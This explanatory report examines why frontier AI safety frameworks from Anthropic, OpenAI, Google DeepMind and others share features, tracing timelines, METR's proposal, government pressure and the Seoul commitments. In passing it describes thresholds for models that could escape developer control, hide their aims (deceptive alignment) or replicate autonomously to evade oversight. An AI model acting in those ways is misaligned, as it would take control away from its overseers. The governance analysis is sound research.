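# Why frontier AI safety frameworks resemble one another: shared templates, outside pressure and copying between companies

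## Safety frameworks, and how to tell copying from a common source

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. The risks are mainly that a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or carry out a major cyberattack, or that it could escape its developer's control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with a framework by November 2025, more than half of which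 had published their first that year.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that all twelve describe safeguards for released models and nine set explicit thresholds of dangerous capability. Companies could have arrived at such shared features by reading one another's frameworks, reading the same outside text, answering the same governments, or thinking separately about the same danger. It is hard to tell which of these happened from the finished documents alone.

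### How a framework works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the company promises stronger safeguards against misuse, theft or loss of control. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High could widen existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards during its development as well.

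In August 2026, after several days of tests on Astra, a model it had not yet released, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September) that the model had met the threshold: with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That finding triggered the requirement for stronger safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

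If the safeguards are missing, the company has to hold back. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training that August, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also extended its monitoring of models, which adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The rule alone does not seem to explain the pause, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments, the early evidence on Astra and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

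Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the same basic steps. Its main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and just below each one is an alert threshold, which is meant to be triggered before a model reaches the critical level. Once a model reaches that level, staff develop and test safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the assessment before the model goes to outside users, so Google halts a release by refusing approval. For misuse risks, Google requires this review only before external release, whereas OpenAI's Critical level also applies during development.

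Anthropic started with a flat prohibition and later qualified it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summed up the company's early policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not bind the company to follow those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. It remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release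 of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

All three of these frameworks have a threshold, a test, a safeguard and some form of halt, but the halts differ in what they stop, who decides, and whether rivals' behaviour matters. Anyone who claims that "the frameworks converged" therefore needs to say which feature converged, at what level of detail, and when.

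The dates matter because the companies revise their frameworks often and may add a feature long after the first edition. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's published version history, the changelog in its current policy, Google DeepMind's list of editions, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Date | Company | Version | Main content or change |
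|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | RSP 1.0 | First framework; "AI Safety Levels" with lists of controls |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (beta) | OpenAI's first version |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | Critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | RSP 2.0 | Capability thresholds paired with required safeguards; new threshold for AI research |
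| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Coverage of deceptive alignment (a model hiding its aims from its developer) |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.1 | Two thresholds for AI research instead of one; new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Two levels, High and Critical; persuasion no longer in scope |
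| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.2 | Sophisticated insiders outside the scope of one security standard |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Harmful manipulation among the risks |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.0 | Full rewrite; company plans separate from industry recommendations |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Lower, "tracked" capability levels; stricter security |
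| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.4 | Fourth revision since February; new wording for the automated-research threshold |

Version 3.1 of Google's framework was still the newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework.

### Four explanations for a shared feature

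A table like this doesn't establish that other companies borrowed directly from Anthropic, meaning that they took features or wording from its framework. Anthropic has encouraged such borrowing, but that isn't evidence that any company did it. A year after the first version of its framework, Anthropic wrote that it had wanted to offer an example from which others might draw inspiration, and it lists "exportable" among the qualities it looks for in risk governance.

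Companies can also take a feature from a shared template, meaning a text written by a third party or by several companies jointly. Security levels are a fairly clear example. Google numbers its levels after a scale by RAND, an American research institute, and recommends level 4 for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for the same kind of model. Because RAND had published its scale, both companies could have taken the level from it without copying each other. The scale alone may not explain why both chose that level for automated AI research.

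Shared pressure is a request, pledge or law that pushes several companies towards the same feature. Examples are the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies pledged to publish frameworks, and SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish them.

The remaining possibility is that companies answered the same problem independently. The thresholds for automated research, discussed earlier, could be an example. Anthropic will treat its threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles or looks set to double, plausibly because of automation. Google has one level for a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at comparable cost, and another for a model whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. A company defining automated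 research will naturally consider what its own researchers cost and how fast they work, so the two companies could well have arrived at such similar thresholds independently, though one could also have drawn on the other's.

Several explanations may hold at once. A company facing a new law might copy a rival's text because doing so seems a safe way to comply, and the law may codify what the rival was already doing.

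*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, distinguishes three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty about what works, which leads organisations to imitate those they regard as successful or legitimate. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share training, standards and contacts across employers. Laws and pledges fit the coercive type, and direct borrowing fits the mimetic type. Templates are harder to classify because they often spread through a professional network of evaluators and safety staff, which is normative, but an unsure company may also adopt one to look legitimate, which is mimetic.

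Conditions in this field favour imitation. Bengio and colleagues found that companies lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk, for linking capabilities to it, and for choosing safeguards to match. But that uncertainty makes a third party's template about as attractive as a competitor's text, so it is little help in telling whether companies copied each other or drew on a common source. DiMaggio and Powell cautioned that their three types are not always distinct in practice.

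*Causes and Conditions of Cross-National Policy Convergence* (2005), by Katharina Holzinger and Christoph Knill, lists five causes of policy convergence between states: imposition, international harmonisation, regulatory competition, transnational communication, and independent problem-solving. Independent problem-solving is a useful addition because DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures all involve outside influence. Transnational communication is too broad a category here, because it covers both a government that copies its neighbour and one that follows an international organisation's model. Holzinger and Knill also treat convergence as an increase in similarity over time, so twelve similar documents from one year are evidence of convergence only if earlier versions were less alike.

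Counting similar cases raises a difficulty known as Galton's problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs among some 350 peoples, and argued from the correlations that certain customs tend to go together. Francis Galton objected that some of these peoples might have got their customs from a common source, in which case Tylor was counting copies of one case as independent. Similarly, nine companies with capability thresholds can't be counted as nine independent judgements that thresholds are the right tool or, if all nine had read the same proposal, as nine acts of copying from Anthropic.

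### Five tests and their weaknesses

The order of publication is the easiest thing to check. It can rule out one direction of borrowing, since a company could hardly have copied a text that nobody had yet written, but it cannot establish that borrowing happened in the other direction. The first to publish also may not have originated the idea. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, though Anthropic published the first one. Drafts also circulate before publication, staff change employers, and a company may follow a practice for months before writing it down.

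A second check is whether a common source already contained the feature. If one did, and the companies had reason to read it, the similarity can be explained without copying between them. But a common source can itself draw on the companies' frameworks. METR compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* from those frameworks and quotes them at length, so a company that took a threshold from that document may have indirectly copied a competitor. Other common sources, such as closed workshops or drafts circulated by email, leave no public trace, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none existed.

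Shared wording is often the best evidence of contact when it is distinctive. The word "tracked" is weak evidence because it is ordinary, and three companies could easily have chosen it separately. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has "Tracked Categories", Google's of April 2026 has "Tracked Capability Levels", and Microsoft also writes of a "tracked capability". OpenAI's categories are areas of risk for which it has mature tests and continuing safeguards, while Google's levels are a lower tier of threshold, for harm that is significant but not severe. Similarly, Microsoft was using the title "Frontier Governance Framework" by 2025 and OpenAI adopted it for a new document in 2026, but all three words are common in the field. An unusual qualification, an arbitrary number or a repeated mistake would be better evidence. Comparing wording also misses companies that paraphrase what they borrow,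 and company lawyers tend to rewrite the drafts they review.

An acknowledgement shows that a company knew of a source, but seldom what the company took from it. In 2025 OpenAI thanked external researchers and "industry peers" for their insights without naming any of them. A footnote to version 3.1 of Google's framework links to guidance from the British government, METR's page on frontier safety policies, Anthropic's policy updates and SB 53 compliance framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the technical reports of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These sources include rivals, templates and outside pressures, but the footnote refers to frameworks in general and does not indicate which source shaped which feature. A missing credit is also hard to interpret, because a company has more reason to credit a government or a non-profit than a competitor.

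The last test is whether a feature appears where a law or pledge applies and is absent where none does. If so, pressure is the likely cause. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, while the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document's risk tiers cover cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU code specifies. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. The return of a closely related risk in a document written with the law in view suggests pressure more than a change of mind. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy or differ from it. But many companies use one document for all purposes, which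 rules out this comparison. Companies also act before a law takes effect, and legislators write existing company practice into law, so a feature that matches a legal requirement may still be older than the law.

### How much a shared feature can show

A small calculation shows why some of this evidence deserves far more weight than the rest. All the probabilities in it are invented. The question is whether company B copied from company A, and the rule for updating on a piece of evidence is:

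odds of copying afterwards = odds of copying before × (probability of the evidence if B copied ÷ probability of the evidence if B did not copy)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio near 1 leaves the odds where they were.

Suppose B's framework contains a feature that a well-known public template recommends. If B copied from A, the chance of finding the feature is 0.9. If B did not, the chance is still 0.8, because B could have read the template. Finding the feature therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, which raises a 20 per cent probability (odds of 1 to 4) to about 22 per cent.

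Suppose that B's text contains an odd phrase that also appears in A's text but in no template. If B copied, it might have kept the phrase or edited it out, so we can put the chance of finding it at 0.5. If B did not copy, the chance of it using the same phrase is perhaps 0.02. Finding the phrase therefore raises the odds of copying 25-fold (0.5 ÷ 0.02), and the same observer's estimate of the probability that B copied rises from 20 per cent to about 86 per cent.

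If B had left out the template feature, the ratio would be 0.1 ÷ 0.2, and the odds of copying would halve. With these numbers, the absence of a standard feature shifts the odds more than its presence does.

Galton's problem arises when frameworks share many features. If ten features come from the same template and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, an observer who treats them as independent will multiply the ratios to get about 3.2 and raise the probability of copying from 20 to 45 per cent. But if B adopted the template as a whole, the ten features deserve roughly the weight of one, which leaves the probability near 22 per cent. A long table of shared features can therefore look like strong evidence of copying while providing hardly any.

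The 25-fold figure is fragile in a different way, because it holds only if nobody has overlooked a common source. If there is a 10 per cent chance that A and B both drew on some unpublished draft, and B would then use the phrase half the time even without copying from A, the probability of the phrase without copying rises from 0.02 to 0.068 (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5), and the ratio drops from 25 to about 7. The phrase is still much better evidence than the template feature, but its value depends heavily on how thoroughly someone has searched for a common source and on how much the companies told each other in private.

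## The first three frameworks, September 2023 to May 2024

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its first policy had encouraged other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, go further in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, stating that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

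A company that models its framework on a rival's is borrowing directly, but a company might also publish sooner because a rival has published, and get its design from somewhere else. Anthropic's wording would be true even if its example had only led the others to publish sooner. Williams and Freund claim direct borrowing, but they name no feature that any company took. They make the remark in passing, while arguing that rivals may now follow Anthropic in loosening their commitments.

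### The order of events

In July 2023 several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists six areas that many of the companies had committed to: testing models, including by attacking them to find flaws (red teaming); sharing information; securing model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model; handling reports of vulnerabilities; labelling AI-generated material; and researching risks. The list includes neither capability thresholds nor a promise to pause, so the commitments can't explain the basic structure of the frameworks, though they may explain why the frameworks cover certain risks.

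All three companies connected their later plans with these commitments. Anthropic said its existing safeguards overlapped significantly with them. OpenAI called its framework another way of meeting them. In *AI Safety Summit: An update on our approach to safety and responsibility*, Google DeepMind (2023) treated them as a baseline for collective industry action.

Anthropic dates the first version of its policy to 19 September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general proposal for such policies a week later. Also in September, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked several AI companies to set out their safety policies before a summit Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November. The first of the request's nine areas was "responsible capability scaling". Under that heading, the government wanted companies to decide in advance which safeguards each level of risk would require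 and when they would pause. The published documents give only the month of the request, so it may have come before or after Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces answers the company sent in a letter of 5 October. On 26 October OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness and a policy to go with it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their replies the next day, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection joined the list late. OpenAI released the beta of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December and Google DeepMind released its framework on 17 May 2024, respectively 90 and 241 days after Anthropic's policy.

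OpenAI's October announcement and Google DeepMind's framework each came about a week before an international summit. OpenAI presented its announcement together with its contributions to the British summit. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the framework at a summit in Seoul the following week. In a forum post at the time, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, one observer hoped that the framework contained so little because it had been rushed out before Seoul, a guess that fits the dates.

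The British request can't be the whole explanation either. Seven companies answered the same questions, but four of them (Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft) still had no framework by the end of May 2024. The other three had the most capable models and had all worked with METR, so this comparison doesn't show why they had frameworks and the other four didn't.

### METR's proposal

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* describes such a policy as a statement of how much capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections. The policy should also specify when it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models, or making them more capable, until those protections improve. METR asked for five components:

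- Limits: which observations about dangerous capabilities would show that further scaling is, or may well be, unsafe.
- Protections: which of the current protective measures the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: how the developer will promptly catch early warning signs that a model is approaching the limits.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and protections can't quickly catch up.
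- Accountability: how the developer ensures that it keeps its commitments, lets outsiders check and criticise them, and avoids changing them in a rushed or opaque way.

One of METR's examples is a language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and have security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the weights. If it could not prevent the misuse, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If its security was too weak, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and develop no more models with such capabilities until the security improved. METR's other example concerns "autonomous replication and adaptation", its term for an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to unfamiliar challenges.

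METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and it expected outsiders to compare and criticise the policies. It had already consulted "several parties", and a footnote there cites discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator, Donelan and Anthropic. METR did not say whom it had consulted, or whether they included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

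The footnote suggests that the British government did not develop "responsible capability scaling" independently. The government's paper sets out seven practices, including thorough risk assessment, thresholds fixed in advance, safeguards committed to at each threshold, preparations to pause, and internal accountability with outside verification. Together, the seven practices cover all five of METR's components. The government said it had consolidated thinking from research institutes, companies and civil society, and that some companies were already following some of the practices. Anthropic was very likely one of the sources, since it had published its policy five weeks earlier and described its approach in its letter to the government. A company that followed the British paper could therefore have adopted an idea from Anthropic or METR without reading either.

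### Whom the companies credit

Anthropic's policy appeared a week before METR's post, but Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework that "inspired our approach" and thanked it for its expertise, particularly in testing for autonomous capabilities. *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, adds that ARC Evals had helped Anthropic write the policy. A company launching a new kind of policy would rather present it as its own invention, so the credit is fairly strong evidence that the idea came from ARC Evals. METR's proposal is not entirely independent of Anthropic, though, because METR published it after working on Anthropic's policy and may have included what it learned there.

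It is less clear whom OpenAI was crediting. In the beta of December 2023, OpenAI recognised other organisations for contributing to action in the field, "for example, via publishing Responsible Scaling Policies", and linked those words to METR's post rather than Anthropic's policy. Anthropic was the only leading developer that had published such a policy, so OpenAI may have meant Anthropic but preferred to link to a non-profit than to a rival. It may also have meant METR, whose post is titled "Responsible Scaling Policies". OpenAI did not say in this passage that it had drawn on either organisation's work.

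OpenAI was more explicit in May 2026, when it wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that its approach "draws on the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies first introduced by METR", as well as on industry best practices. OpenAI wrote this more than two years after the beta and three months after Anthropic had claimed credit, so it is weaker evidence about 2023 than a statement from the time would be. But it is consistent with the finding by FAS that the beta was structurally similar to METR's outline despite its new terminology.

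Google DeepMind credited more sources than either of the others. In version 1.0, Google wrote that the broader conversation on "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term, had informed the framework. A footnote links to the British paper, METR's post, Anthropic's announcement of its policy and OpenAI's Preparedness page. In the acknowledgements, Google thanks only one outside organisation, METR, for contributing its expertise. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) also uses the British term, and adds that the framework builds on the company's own research into testing models for critical capabilities.

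Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's policy as background, which OpenAI did not do. But, as in version 3.1, the footnote does not link any source to a particular feature. METR is the only organisation outside government that all three companies have credited.

### How far the designs match

OpenAI's beta (OpenAI, 2023) has five "key elements" and METR's proposal has five components, but the two lists don't match. OpenAI's list includes the search for unknown kinds of risk and the work of a dedicated team, while METR's includes neither. Even so, each of METR's components has a counterpart in all three frameworks, though Google DeepMind had barely begun on accountability.

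| METR's component | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | AI Safety Levels, one for the model as a whole | Four levels, Low to Critical, in each of four risk categories | Critical Capability Levels in four domains |
| Protections | A set of safety and security standards for each level | Tighter security for models at High or Critical before safeguards | Separate scales for security (0 to 4) and deployment (0 to 3) |
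| Evaluation | Includes attacks by expert red teams before deployment at level 3 | New tests whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic advance | "Early warning" tests for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Response | Pause in training if safety procedures fall behind | No release above Medium, no further development above High | Hold on deployment or development, or additional protocols |
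| Accountability | Board approval; consultation of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before changes | Safety Advisory Group to advise leadership and the board; third-party audits | Role of outside bodies still under study |

(Effective compute is a measure of a model's scale that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.)

This likeness does little to show who copied whom, because METR's post and Anthropic's policy contain the same five components. A better test is whether rivals adopted something Anthropic had added to METR's scheme. Anthropic's most distinctive addition was its system of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Level 1 is for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2, where Anthropic placed the models of the time, is for systems that show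 early signs of dangerous capabilities that are not yet of practical use. A model reaches level 3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or if it shows low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised to write the safeguards for it before reaching level 3.

OpenAI instead used a scorecard that gives a model separate grades for cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and autonomy, and it defined all four grades in each category from the start. It said it separated the categories partly because capabilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate, and partly because separate categories allow more closely tailored tests and safeguards. OpenAI also grades each model with and without safeguards. Anthropic's levels require stricter measures for more dangerous models, whereas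 OpenAI may release a model once its measures have brought every grade down to Medium. Both rules tie release to safeguards, as METR had proposed, but OpenAI is very unlikely to have produced its rule by editing Anthropic's text.

Google DeepMind didn't adopt the safety levels either, although it had considered something similar. In its reply to the British government, it said it was exploring a spectrum of risk categories for models, with recommended safeguards for each. Staff would assign a model to a category before training by comparing its projected performance with that of similar models, and would check during training that it was not significantly exceeding the prediction. After training, an expert committee could review the evidence and adjust the category. As in Anthropic's system, a model's single category would have determined its safeguards.

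By then Anthropic's policy had been public for more than five weeks, so Google DeepMind may have had it in mind. But grading hazards and matching precautions to the grade is an old practice, which Anthropic itself had taken from biosafety. Google DeepMind's published framework took a different approach. For each domain, the company identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then set a Critical Capability Level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so.

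The testing schedule is more likely to have been borrowed. Anthropic's first policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's schedule has the same two triggers, except that the compute threshold is sixfold. This combination is specific enough to suggest contact, though the companies could have arrived at it separately. Any contact may have been indirect, since METR had advised both companies and published a guide with sample language for each component of a framework.

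### A shared term and a rejected name

In October 2023, the plans of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more like each other than like Anthropic's earlier announcement. OpenAI said its Preparedness team would deal with persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats, and "autonomous replication and adaptation". A day later, Google DeepMind listed biosecurity, persuasion and manipulation, cybersecurity, and autonomous replication and adaptation as its priorities for new tests. Anthropic had named only two broad sources of catastrophe, deliberate misuse and models acting autonomously against their designers' intent.

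Neither company could have copied the other's published list in a day. They could have talked privately, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, which both belonged to, or drawn on the same research. They seem to have shared a source for at least the fourth item, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which is METR's term. METR noted that companies had already promised the White House to test for "self-replication", so a more obvious term was available. Both companies used METR's term within about a month of its post, which suggests that both knew its work.

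OpenAI had been in touch with METR for longer than that. Before releasing GPT-4, it gave METR's parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, early access to test whether the model could replicate itself and gather resources. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), the company's note for the British summit, reported that early versions of GPT-4 had been ineffective at this in preliminary experiments. The shared term is therefore evidence of a link to METR that predates any published framework, not evidence that OpenAI borrowed from Anthropic.

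The published frameworks dropped the phrase as a heading but kept most of the idea. OpenAI renamed the category "model autonomy", and a model reaches one of its Critical thresholds if it can profitably survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction. A model reaches Google DeepMind's autonomy threshold if it can acquire resources by itself and use them to run additional copies on rented hardware. Both thresholds are close to METR's definition.

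In the same note, OpenAI explained that it would not call its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) because capabilities can rise dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. METR had already defined "scaling" broadly enough to include better tools, prompting and fine-tuning, so OpenAI was objecting more to the word than to the kind of policy. Its explanation suggests that it expected readers to take the new policy for an RSP. OpenAI had trouble settling on another name, since it called the policy a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" when it announced its Preparedness team.

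OpenAI also had its own precedent, a Deployment Safety Board run jointly with Microsoft. By OpenAI's account, the board had to approve any model above a certain capability threshold before either company could deploy it. It first reviewed GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. OpenAI pointed out that the board already had features discussed in connection with responsible scaling policies, such as a focus on the most capable systems and a strong emphasis on adversarial testing. The board fell well short of a framework, because it ruled only on deployment and not on training. OpenAI also had an interest, in October 2023, in appearing not to have started late. Still, it had been using a capability threshold to control releases about six months before Anthropic published its policy.

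### People as a channel

People also carry ideas between organizations. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of its proposal, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and, as Williams and Freund note, led the development of version 3.0 of its policy. His move came too late to explain any likeness among the first three frameworks, but it complicates comparisons with later versions of Anthropic's policy, because a feature that resembles METR's early thinking may have come through Karnofsky rather than through METR's publications.

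In 2023 and 2024, METR's staff were probably the more important channel. The small organisation had tested Claude and GPT-4 before their release, helped Anthropic write its policy, and contributed expertise to Google DeepMind's. Its staff could have passed on Anthropic's solutions as easily as their own, perhaps without mentioning where they came from. Google DeepMind's testing schedule might have come from Anthropic in this way, without Google DeepMind copying any of Anthropic's text.

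### Whether Anthropic set the pace

Anthropic has a stronger claim to credit for the timing of the frameworks than for their design. METR could recommend that a developer restrict itself, but it had no models to sell, and only a developer could show that a business was willing to do so. Anthropic published a policy, formally approved by its board, under which it might have to pause training. It also assured customers that current uses of Claude would not change. Anthropic hoped that if other leading developers adopted the policy as a standard, it might create a "race to the top", in which companies compete to solve safety problems. OpenAI announced its own policy 37 days later.

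Anthropic's policy also gave critics a standard for judging companies that had none. Soares (2023), in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, judged that none of the replies to the British government was close to adequate, but that some were importantly better than others. One commenter rated Anthropic's position well above OpenAI's because it included a concrete policy with tests and commitments, but said OpenAI's promised document might change this. Another thought Anthropic's commitments were much less concrete than people supposed, but said the other leading developers had no scaling policies. When OpenAI released the beta of its framework in December, the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* treated it as a responsible scaling policy under another name and invited readers to compare it with Anthropic's policy and METR's components.

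Comparisons like these could well have embarrassed OpenAI into moving faster, but they come from a small community of people already worried about AI, and OpenAI has not said that they influenced it. OpenAI also had other reasons to act that autumn. It had made the White House commitments in July and had to answer the British government's question about capability scaling, so it would probably have made some statement in October even without Anthropic. It is less certain that OpenAI would have followed with a full framework by December, and Anthropic's example could have mattered most to that step.

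The argument from timing is weak for Google DeepMind. The company was already exploring a framework in October 2023, but took nearly seven more months to publish one, just before the Seoul summit. Both of its main rivals had frameworks by then, which may have made it awkward to attend without one. If so, OpenAI's example contributed to the pressure as well as Anthropic's.

The record supports Anthropic's statement that the frameworks were broadly similar and, for OpenAI, that the second came within a few months of the first. Anthropic's policy may have encouraged the other two, more plausibly OpenAI's than Google DeepMind's, though neither company has said so. Williams and Freund's stronger claim does not fit these two companies well. Both credited METR and designed their own thresholds, and the testing schedule seems to be the only specific feature that may have come from Anthropic. The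 claim could fit later companies better, since they had three finished frameworks to work from.

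## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

Companies that wrote their frameworks after May 2024 had three finished examples to work from, and most had also promised to publish a framework. On 21 May, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the British and South Korean governments opened a summit in Seoul by announcing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later.

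Thirteen of the original sixteen companies had no framework when they signed. They agreed to publish one by the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for missing the deadline.

### What the companies promised

AGORA's archived copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. In the preamble, the companies promise to show how they have met these commitments by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks". They may change their approach as the science develops, but must make the changes public and give their reasons.

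| Paragraph | What the company undertakes | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | To assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, considering capabilities, context and the effect of safeguards | Which risks to assess, which tests to run, and how often |
| II. Thresholds | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, monitor how close a model is to them, and explain how it chose them, with examples | Where the thresholds lie, and whether they measure capability, estimated risk or something else |
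| III. Mitigations | To explain how it will identify and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights | Which safeguards belong to which threshold |
| IV. Halting | To continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all | Who makes that judgement, and on what evidence |
| V. Improvement | To keep investing in its ability to do all this, and to take account of emerging best practice | How much to invest |
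| VI. Governance | To assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and keep its internal accountability under review | Whether its board has any part in this |
| VII. Transparency | To publish how it is carrying out the commitments, and share further detail with trusted actors such as its home government | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
| VIII. Outsiders | To explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and its adherence | Whether to involve outsiders |

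In paragraph IV, a company promises to abandon a model that it cannot make safe enough. This looks like the strictest commitment, but the company itself sets the risk threshold, under paragraph II, and judges whether the risk exceeds it. A company could therefore meet both paragraphs by setting a threshold so high that it would never have to stop. The main protections against this are that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and that companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their governments, when they set one.

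The commitments do not define "severe" or list the risks that a framework should cover. Governments went a little further the next day, when 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, as the UK government reported in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They agreed that severe risks could come from a model that helps non-state groups to get chemical or biological weapons, or from one that can evade human oversight, for example by "autonomous replication and adaptation", which is again METR's term. Most of the later frameworks also cover cyberattacks. The companies that wrote them must have got that risk from somewhere else, because it is missing from both the companies' pledge and the British summary of the governments' statement.

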